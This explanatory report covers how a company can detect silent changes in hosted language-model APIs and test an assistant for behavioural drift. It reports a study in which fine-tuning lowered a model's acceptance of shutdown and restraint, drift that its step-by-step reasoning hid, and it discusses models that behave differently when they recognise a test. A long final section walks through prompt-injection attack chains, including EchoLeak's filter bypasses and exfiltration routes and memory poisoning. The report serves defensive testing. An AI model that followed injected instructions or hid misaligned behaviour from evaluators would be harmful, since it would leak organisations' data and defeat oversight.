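If a service returns no logprobs, the customer has to compare its answers instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, which can be a hosted service and a reference copy of the same weights, or one service at two dates. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. If the sources behave identically, answers from different sources should be as similar on average as answers from the same source.

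The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources were identical, it would be close to zero, and a permutation test again shows how far from zero it could be by chance.

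In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation and hidden watermarks in the text. The test did much worse in the comparison with logprob tracking, probably because that benchmark contained many tiny changes.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models against Meta's published weights in summer 2024, and 11 failed. Every Perplexity endpoint they tested failed, and one differed from the published weights as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The authors didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

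Model Equality Testing is too expensive to run every hour on many endpoints. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper method based on the same near-ties that make answers unrepeatable. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature 0, the answer to such a prompt varies between the two tokens from one request to the next. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the answer stops varying.

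The formula for token probabilities shows why low temperature helps. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update puts one ahead by 0.05 in score. At T = 1, the probability of that token being chosen over the other rises from 50% to about 51%, a change that would take thousands of samples to detect. At T = 0.01, the gap becomes 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the probability rises to 99.3%. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit if two tokens tie for the highest score and falls to zero if one token leads alone.

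To find border inputs, the method sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts, and each later check needs only three new answers per prompt. A single prompt would be unreliable, because when two answers are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the samples match within every prompt in only about one check in 1,000.

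The border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year in a benchmark like the one for logprob tracking, but with nine models and a wider range of alterations. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on about three-quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. After detecting a change, the customer may have to search for new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

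They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That rate is much higher than in the earlier field study, but they had picked mostly cheap endpoints, so it is weak evidence about hosted models in general. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model twice the size. Software that requested the old model by name then got the new one, which customers could miss if they didn't read the changelog.

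### Providers that substitute a cheaper model

A provider could also deceive customers by billing for a large model and serving a smaller or quantised one. Cai and colleagues examined how well customers could detect this, and their results are discouraging.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work, because models can rarely state their own size or precision correctly and a hidden system prompt can make one model identify itself as another. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart, but they did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantised copy. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

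Model Equality Testing can detect quantisation in some large models, but a provider can defeat it by using the quantised model for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantised model with 80% from the genuine one, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised copy. That is well below the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, so a customer would be wise to try the test on a known substitution before relying on it. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

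Cruder fraud is easier to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One reseller's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answers to mathematics and science questions differed detectably from the official models' answers. Passing the test wouldn't have proved the reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

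Logprobs give stronger evidence of substitution when the auditor has a trusted copy of the model for comparison, but nobody outside the provider has such a copy of a proprietary model. Cai and colleagues found that the most robust remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that lets outsiders verify which software and weights it is running. On a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, it cut throughput by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by about 16%. However, the provider has to install it, which a provider that intends to cheat has no reason to do.

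The procurement company buys directly from a large provider, so deliberate substitution is probably a smaller worry than an ordinary update or fault. Substitution matters more for a company that buys through a reseller at a suspiciously low price.

### Where detection falls short

The most sensitive method needs logprobs, which few services return. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and got them from 164, or 23%. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the providers that returned none in March 2025. The token-only method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible token comes only after a long and variable passage that the customer can't see.

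A provider can also make testing harder, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. This raised the cost of a one-token test on OpenRouter. A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored logprobs, although it would risk its reputation if a customer found inconsistencies elsewhere.

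A one-token test misses changes that don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. The test would probably also miss a new safety filter that reacts only to certain requests. Rare faults can go undetected too. On most days in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error, a monitor that sent 24 randomly routed requests would not have reached a wrong server.

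A test that detects a change does not show whether the change is harmful. One of the 37 suspected changes appeared to affect only how the service spelled out its tokens, since the probabilities behind them stayed the same. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. These changes may not have affected anyone's work. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a difference and the change in accuracy on coding problems (R² = 0.39, meaning that the size of the difference accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in the accuracy change). An alarm on the procurement assistant's model is therefore a reason to run the company's own test questions, which can show whether the assistant still reads delivery terms correctly.

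## Measuring whether a change matters

When a monitor flags a change or a provider announces a new version, the procurement company has to check whether its assistant still does its job. It needs a behavioural test set, a fixed collection of requests that it runs on the old and new versions and scores by the same rules. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute. *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that ranks first on coding tests but keeps breaking a financial firm's formatting rules.

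### What to put in the test set

The company should score five kinds of behaviour separately. Task accuracy is whether the assistant gives the right price or delivery date. Output format is whether the purchasing software can read the reply. Refusal errors include revealing one supplier's prices to another and declining a harmless request for a price history. Tool choice matters because, as Badagi and colleagues note, an agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty route. For example, an assistant that recites standard delivery terms without opening the contract will be right only when the contract uses those terms. Safety-relevant conduct includes whether the assistant reports that a search failed and whether it sends emails nobody asked for.

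An average over all five can hide a serious change in one. If refusals make up a tenth of the cases and the assistant scores 20 points lower on them, the average falls by only two points. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary run of the fine-tuning study mentioned earlier, which measured seven kinds of conduct. A model trained on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

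The scoring rules must stay fixed too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a small experiment in which changing only the filter that picks the final answer out of each reply raised one model's measured accuracy on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%. A company that improves its scoring code should therefore rescore the old version's saved replies before comparing them with the new version's.

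Some test cases are more informative than others. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a large benchmark ten times with some randomness and found that nearly half the questions always came out the same way. The remaining questions accounted for about 86% of the changes that appeared when they tested a quantised model. Dropping the unchanging questions saves money on accuracy tests, but it would be a mistake when testing rules the assistant must never break, because a case that always passes today may be the most important one to keep. In *RADE*, a proposed framework for judging deployed systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend adding a set of recent requests to the fixed one and reporting failures by severity.

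### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for comparing version t of a system with version t+1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the company runs 400 requests through both versions. If the new version passes 22 requests to a buyer where the old version answered them, and no other outcomes change, D is 22/400, or 5.5%.

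D misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version gave a delivery time of 30 days and the new one gives 60, both outcomes count as answers and D stays at zero. D also doesn't distinguish improvements from failures, so someone has to read the cases that changed. Abbas and colleagues advise using D alongside a score for correctness. They haven't tested it on a real system.

The same count works for changes between right and wrong answers, which researchers call "flips". *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that compressed models often scored within two points of the originals while at least 5% of their answers changed. Singh later collected 1,707 such comparisons from public records. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

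Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has altered the model. Rerunning a small Llama model, or moving it to different hardware or serving software, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores, even at temperature 0. Sampling at a higher temperature can produce many more flips. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, the forerunner of the fine-tuning study, Kaplan (2026) ran an unchanged model twice at temperature 0.7 on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. On nine of them, almost a quarter, the model was right in one run and wrong in the other.

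### Paired comparison and minimum detectable drift

Suppose the company runs 400 cases on both versions and 40 of them, or 10%, change between right and wrong. The other 360 reveal nothing about which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each of the 40 is as likely to be an old mistake corrected as a new one made. Kübler and colleagues build their test on this coin toss, adapting a method that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. When there is no real difference, the standard error of the change in accuracy, meaning its typical size by chance, is

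SE = √(p/N) = √(0.10/400) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

where p is the share of cases that flip and N is the number of cases. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give about 2.1 points at 90% accuracy. The paired figure is smaller because both versions face the same hard questions.

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that the test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Here it is 4.4 points, or 2.8 standard errors. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, but a true change of exactly that size would give a significant result only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires a true change 0.84 standard errors larger. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the minimum detectable drift to 2.2 points takes four times as many cases, or 1,600.

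Now suppose that 27 of the 40 changed cases are new mistakes and 13 are corrections, a net drop of 3.5 points. If mistakes and corrections were equally likely, a split at least this bad would occur about 2% of the time, so the drop is probably real. A test of this size would miss a true drop of 3.5 points about four times in ten.

If five scores are tested separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, at least one will give a false alarm about 23% of the time when nothing has changed. Testing each score at the 1% level reduces that to about 5%, but raises the minimum detectable drift on 400 cases from 4.4 to 5.4 points. Kübler and colleagues also suggest pooling all the cases, which works best when every task gets slightly worse. They pair this with a test of the largest drop, which is better at detecting a decline in only one task.

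If the company writes 80 questions in five wordings each, it has 400 cases, but they provide less evidence than 400 separate questions because an assistant that misreads one wording will often misread all five. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In Kaplan's drift study, related paraphrases up to tripled the variance, and an increase that large would raise the company's minimum detectable drift from 4.4 to about 7.7 points. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program repeatedly draws 80 questions at random, allowing repeats and keeping all five wordings of each question together. It recalculates the change for each of thousands of draws to measure how much the result varies.

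Asking each question several times also makes smaller drifts detectable. Miller calculated that, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers to each instead of using one cuts the minimum detectable drift from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Lowering the temperature to make the results look steadier is a bad idea because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

### Null tests and claims of no change

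These formulas leave out some practical sources of noise, so the company should also run a null test by putting the unchanged version through the whole procedure twice. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations in the drift study. The configurations' scores on the self-interest questions typically differed by about three points between runs, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

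Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between server instances. The company can't choose its provider's servers, but it can alternate requests to the old and new versions over the same hours. It should also save at least two full sets of the old version's replies before the provider retires that version.

Finding no significant drop doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent, because a small enough test will find nothing. Singh recommends choosing a margin m in advance and claiming equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within ±m. When the versions really are equal, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of showing it is

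N = p × ((1.645 + 1.282)/m)²

If 10% of cases flip, testing for a margin of four points requires about 535 cases, and a margin of two points requires about 2,140. The case counts in Singh's tables are too low because Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives only about a 60% chance of confirming that two equally good versions are equivalent. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a numerical margin set beforehand. Singh's paper is a single-author preprint about compression, so a company should use the flip rate from its own tests rather than Singh's.

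### Kaplan's study of drift hidden by reasoning

Kaplan's October 2026 preprint shows why a test plan should include the reasoning setting. The study used two models with public weights: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all; the rest were correct. Kaplan mainly compared each model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

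None of the main test questions, or probes, concerned medicine. Thirty tested whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't need, which Kaplan called self-interest probes. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each had six wordings. Another 35 prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies as aligned (declining, accepting or refusing, as appropriate) or not.

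In a sample of 60 replies, the classifier agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. In a separate check on harmful requests, it agreed on 71 of 72 replies. When it rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. These checks are weaker evidence than the figures suggest, because one reviewer was an AI and Kaplan labelled only 20 of the 60 replies.

The table gives changes in the aligned rate on self-interest probes, in percentage points, relative to the model trained only on correct advice. The last two rows give the share of answers to new medical questions that the classifier labelled harmful.

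| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
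| Harmful medical advice, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At a 75% harmful share, Qwen with reasoning on was 1.2 points less aligned on the self-interest probes, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30.4 points less aligned. Two later runs without reasoning gave drops of 20.9 and 22.9 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but all three are far larger than 1.2. Readings of the model's internal activations had moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful version, so the training had clearly changed the model.

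A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. At the 75% share, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drop from 20.9 to 4.7 points, even though the limit usually stopped the model before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, though that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that either fine-tuning on examples without reasoning mainly altered the model's direct answers, or reasoning let its original safety training take effect again, but the experiments don't show which.

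With reasoning off, even fine-tuning on correct medical answers lowered Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points. Kaplan had not planned this comparison, and the harmful-request test was too small to reliably detect changes of less than 11 to 23 points.

The study is a single-author preprint on two small models, and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately. Most doses had only one training run, and Kaplan tested no closed models or provider updates. The study can't show how often ordinary updates cause hidden drift, or whether reasoning hides drift as effectively in a larger model. It does show that a model can pass a test with reasoning on and still show drift with reasoning off, which a company can check cheaply.

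### AI judges

Code can check a price or a tool call, but deciding whether a reply was evasive requires reading it. When there are thousands of replies, companies usually have another model do this. These AI judges' scores aren't fully repeatable. In the earlier study of output quality, Kaplan's judge scored replies twice on a seven-point scale and gave the same rating 86% of the time. Kaplan also cites work by Yagubyan, in which judges choosing the better of two replies changed their choice on 13.6% of repeat trials.

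A judge's bias is less of a problem for detecting drift than for deciding whether a reply is good. In the earlier study, a second judge gave ratings 0.36 points lower on average but ranked the model configurations in the same order. A judge that marks everything 0.36 points too low does so both before and after an update, so the error disappears when the company subtracts one score from the other. For the same reason, Kaplan argues that a judge needn't be more capable than the model it scores. Most of the noise in the drift study came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would have improved precision more than finding a better judge.

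The bias cancels only partly when a judge misses some failures. The classifier that labelled medical advice recognised only 77% of known harmful answers. If a model's true rate of harmful advice rose from 10% to 30%, the rate measured with that classifier would rise from 7.7% to 23.1%, or 15.4 points instead of 20. If the classifier never recognised the new kind of failure, the measured rate would not rise. An update could also change the bias itself. For example, if a judge favours long answers and the new version writes longer ones, the score can rise even though the work is no better.

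A null test can't reveal these faults, because both of its samples come from the same version of the assistant. The company should have buyers label a sample of replies from each version without knowing which is which, then check whether the judge's error rate differs between the two versions. It should also pin the judge's version. If the judge changes anyway, the company can rescore the saved replies from both versions of the assistant with the new judge.

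### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods could give misleading results if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A constant judge bias doesn't solve this problem, because the model's behaviour in the test is unrepresentative.

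In Kaplan's study, two AI judges rated how much the probes looked like test questions, giving them an average of six out of seven. However, the self-interest probes that looked most like tests showed no more drift than the others. Qwen's mentions of being tested peaked at 75% of probes when Kaplan put 100 examples of harmful advice in its prompt, and that condition produced no drift. These results give some reassurance about accidental drift, but little about a model that deliberately hides a change, which the study didn't test.

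The format of a test also affects its result. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. The procurement company should therefore test the assistant with real past emails and quotations, with private details replaced, and give it working copies of its usual tools. Kaplan recommends drawing questions unpredictably from real use but hasn't tested whether this prevents a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

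### A test plan for the procurement assistant

The following plan covers ordinary work. Testing resistance to prompt injection needs a separate set of cases because attackers adapt. The last column assumes that 10% of cases change outcome and that the company tests each score at the 5% significance level.

| Behaviour | Cases | Scoring | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 400 past questions with known answers | Code compares prices, dates and clause numbers | 4.4 points |
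| Output format | The same 400 replies | Code tries to read each reply into the purchasing software | 4.4 points |
| Refusing forbidden requests | 100 requests for another supplier's prices | AI judge, with buyers checking a sample | 8.9 points |
| Answering permitted requests | 100 similar but legitimate requests | AI judge, with buyers checking a sample | 8.9 points |
| Tool choice | 200 requests with a known correct sequence of tool calls | Code reads the tool log | 6.3 points |
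| Safety-relevant conduct | 60 situations, such as a failed search, in three wordings each | Tool log and AI judge | 6.6 to 11.4 points, depending on how closely related the wordings are |

Suppose the assistant normally uses medium reasoning effort and its software switches to low when the service is busy. The company should test both settings, and also test with reasoning off or at the lowest setting the provider allows. It should compare the old and new versions at the same setting, record the token limit, and count unanswered requests separately. After fine-tuning on correct advice, Kaplan's reasoning model ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of probes, which it had almost never done before. A test that discards such attempts would hide the problem.

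The plan has 980 distinct requests. Running each version twice at each of three reasoning settings takes 11,760 runs, less than a quarter of the number of items the assistant receives each day. The two runs of the old version serve as the null test, and the company can average both runs of each version to reduce noise in the main comparison.

The averages are too coarse for the forbidden requests, because a single leaked price could lose the company a supplier. Someone should read every reply in that group that reveals a price, whether or not the overall score has moved. A version that leaks nothing in 100 independent requests could have a true leak rate of up to about 3%, so the company may want to test several hundred more forbidden requests before deciding whether to accept an update.

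## How prompt injection attacks on enterprise assistants work

When the procurement company tests the assistant on ordinary work, it assumes that everyone who writes to the assistant wants it to succeed. An attacker looks for a way to get text into the assistant, information worth taking and a way to get that information out. The company can look for these first by drawing up an exposure map.

### Mapping the exposure

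The map consists of three lists. The first covers every channel through which an outsider's text can reach the model. These include emails and web pages, as well as less obvious channels such as attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, file names, hidden metadata, log entries and error messages from outside services. For each channel, the company should ask who could have written any part of what comes through it. A contract in the company's own store counts as outside text if the other party's lawyers drafted some of its clauses.

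The second list covers every private source the system can read. It includes anything the software automatically adds to the model's input, such as memory notes and earlier turns of the conversation, and anything the model can fetch with a tool. An assistant that works with an employee's permissions can often read everything the employee can, which is usually far more than one task needs. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, a configuration step sets the data sources in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes researchers at Noma Security as saying that the system then has "persistent access" to those sources for every user's queries.

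The third list covers every way the assistant can send out data or take action, including emails and links. A link's address can contain data, which the server at that address records when someone clicks. An image's address can also contain data, but no click is needed because the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the page. The list also includes payments, calls to outside services, running code and saving notes for later sessions.

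To steal data, an attacker needs one item from each list: text containing instructions for the model, a private source to steal from, and an exit that carries the data to a place the attacker can read. If any is missing, the attacker may still disrupt the assistant but can't steal data through it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and notes that the same kind of theft had already appeared in a dozen products.

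An assistant can cause other kinds of harm with less access. An agent that can make payments can lose the company money without reading any private data. An assistant that only ranks quotations can do damage if hidden text changes the ranking and a buyer acts on it. The company should therefore also mark every channel through which an outsider's text could trigger an action or influence a decision.

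### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on an enterprise assistant is EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chat messages. Aim Labs, the security company Aim Security's research department, found the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account, on which Willison has commented. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the attack in *EchoLeak*, using public material and without reproducing it.

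The attacker sends one email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, private data ends up in the attacker's server log. Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click a link or approve anything, although the employee does still have to use Copilot.

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program that checks incoming text for injected instructions before it reaches the model. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the employee, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Business emails often contain instructions to their recipients, so a filter strict enough to catch this one would probably block many legitimate messages. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training examples.

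Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Search systems like this often convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would be retrieved for only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that repeated the instructions under headings on many common workplace subjects, expecting the system to split it into separate passages. Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. No safeguard stopped Copilot from retrieving an outsider's email alongside internal documents.

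The model then read the email together with the employee's private material. The injected instructions directed it to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. He considers this the core of the attack and compares it to a program borrowing a more privileged program's access, the confused-deputy problem that the NCSC's David C described. Copilot's permission checks didn't help, because the employee was entitled to see everything Copilot had fetched.

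To get the data out, the attacker needed Copilot to display that address. Copilot's filter removed links to outside sites from answers, but only if they were written in one particular form. Markdown, the notation Copilot used to format its answers, also allows a link whose address appears separately, further down the text, and the filter missed links written that way. At this point the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

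Aim Labs removed the need for a click by using an image instead of a link. Markdown also lets writers give an image's address separately, and the filter missed that too. The browser would have requested the image automatically, but Microsoft's content security policy blocked the request. The policy lists the sites from which the browser may load material on a given page, and the attacker's server wasn't on it.

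The list did include Microsoft's own services, some of which fetch other addresses on request. Aim Labs first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a route through Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that required nothing from the employee. The browser requested the image through Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request, with the stolen data in the address, to the attacker's server.

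The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer. Copilot normally cites its sources, so the instruction removed the clue most likely to make an employee suspicious. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

Each safeguard covered only part of the danger it was meant to prevent. The link filter checked for only one notation, and the content policy checked the first server to receive a request but not where the request went next. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim had a commercial reason to stress this point because it sold a product meant to stop such attacks, but Microsoft also treated the flaw as serious. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

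Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips separately addressed links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes deal with the notation and some of the untrusted input, but the model is just as likely as before to follow a well-disguised instruction.

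Nobody is known to have been harmed by EchoLeak. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said there was no evidence of criminals using the attack. Both assurances come from Microsoft, which was probably in a good position to check because data stolen by the final route would have passed through its Teams service, but neither account explains how Microsoft checked. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is accurate in that the target was a product in commercial use, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

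### Demonstrations through other channels

About a year after the EchoLeak fix, researchers got data out of Copilot again. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins with a link to Microsoft's genuine site. The link contains a prepared search query, which Copilot treated as instructions as well as search terms. One click made Copilot search the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which might contain a login code, in the address of an image.

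Microsoft's software converted such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, a permitted site with a search tool that fetches any picture whose address it receives. Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports no publicly known exploitation at the time of disclosure.

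SearchLeak adds two entries to the exposure map. The first is links that open the assistant with a question already filled in, which let in outsiders' text. That text arrives as the employee's own request, so a model trained to ignore instructions in documents would have no reason to ignore it. The second is any permitted service that fetches web addresses on behalf of others, which can also let data out. EchoLeak had already shown this with Teams, and the same assistant was still exposed through Bing.

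In the GeminiJack attack, which Noma Security disclosed in December 2025, an attacker could hide instructions in a shared Google document, an email or a calendar invitation. According to SecurityWeek, employees didn't need to open the item, because Gemini Enterprise would follow the instructions when one of them asked about a related subject. TechNadu reports that the stolen data left through an image tag that the system failed to filter. Google has since updated the product.

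Shared documents are harder to secure than email because companies rarely screen them as carefully. In Noma's example, a document about budgets, shared without a notification, could affect any employee who later searched for that subject, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim in advance. A company that lists only its email gateway as an entry point would miss this route.

The trigger for GrafanaGhost, reported in April 2026, was a log entry. Companies use Grafana to display measurements and logs from their computer systems, and it often holds financial and customer data. Noma found that Grafana's AI assistant could pick up an attacker's instructions when someone worked with a log entry, then send private data out in an image request. A stranger can put text in a website's log by visiting the site, because the log usually records the addresses that visitors ask for. Logs are easy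 to overlook because software writes them.

Noma and Grafana disagree about how much the victim had to do. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports that the attack needed no user interaction. According to a summary on daily.dev, Grafana replied that it needed a good deal of interaction and that the assistant warned the user. Noma insists that it took fewer than two steps and ran silently. The dispute affects how likely the attack was to succeed, but Grafana belongs on a customer's map of systems at risk either way, because the company patched the part of its software that displays images. Noma said it had not seen anyone use the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*.

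Manus is an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email containing a hidden instruction, and Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. But the researchers noticed that the agent had started to carry out the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it. They wondered what would happen if the mechanism didn't detect the danger in time.

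The researchers tried several encodings before succeeding with an obscure way of writing JavaScript that uses very few different characters. The agent, Manus, apparently tried to decode the text to read it, but its decoding method also ran the text as a program on its server. Manus warned the user only after the program had run. The program was a harmless test statement, and the researchers reported the flaw, which Manus no longer has.

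A warning is therefore a safeguard only if the software waits for someone to read the warning before acting. The case also shows that code execution is another way for data to leave the system. Many agents can run code to open a file or do a calculation, and their owners may not realize that an email could trigger that tool.

### Attacks that persist in memory

The attacks described so far end with the conversation, but an attack through stored memory carries over into later ones. The assistant saves an outsider's instruction as a note in one conversation and follows it in another. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a mock assistant they built. Their instruction was harmless, but the method would work equally well for an instruction to copy future replies to an outside address.

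Memory makes the exposure map harder to draw, because the three items needed for theft don't have to enter in the same conversation. Suppose the procurement company bars the assistant from searching contracts while it processes new emails. An email could still plant a note in the assistant's memory. When a buyer asks about a competitor's contract weeks later, the note, the private prices and the email tool are all available. A review of either conversation alone would find one of the necessary items missing.

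The note may also look more trustworthy than the email. Software can label an incoming email as external, but a note often contains the assistant's own summary and is stored among genuine notes. Unless the software records where each note came from, neither the model nor an engineer can trace a note to a supplier's claim. Deleting the original email does not remove the instruction from the note.

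A single successful injection can also affect many answers if the assistant has memory. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. An attacker who sends 200 emails to an equally resistant assistant can therefore expect about one success. Without memory, that success would affect one conversation. If it saves a note about a supplier to the assistant's memory, and buyers ask about that supplier ten times a week, the note could affect up to about 130 answers in three months. The model may not follow the note every time, but the attacker needs only some of those answers to be wrong.

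### Attempts on the live web

Researchers have searched live web pages for injected instructions to learn whether criminals are attempting these attacks, because demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible.

In a post of 23 April 2026, Google describes searching Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for prompt injections. Google first looked for typical phrases. Most of the matches came from articles explaining prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each passage and then had people check the results.

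Much of what remained was harmless or self-serving. Some site owners had hidden jokes that changed an assistant's tone, some tried to keep AI systems away, and others told assistants to recommend their business over its rivals. Google also found commands meant to delete every file on a user's machine, which it thought unlikely to succeed, and a few attempts to steal data. The data-theft attempts were less sophisticated than the rest, and Google saw no significant use of the techniques researchers had published in 2025.

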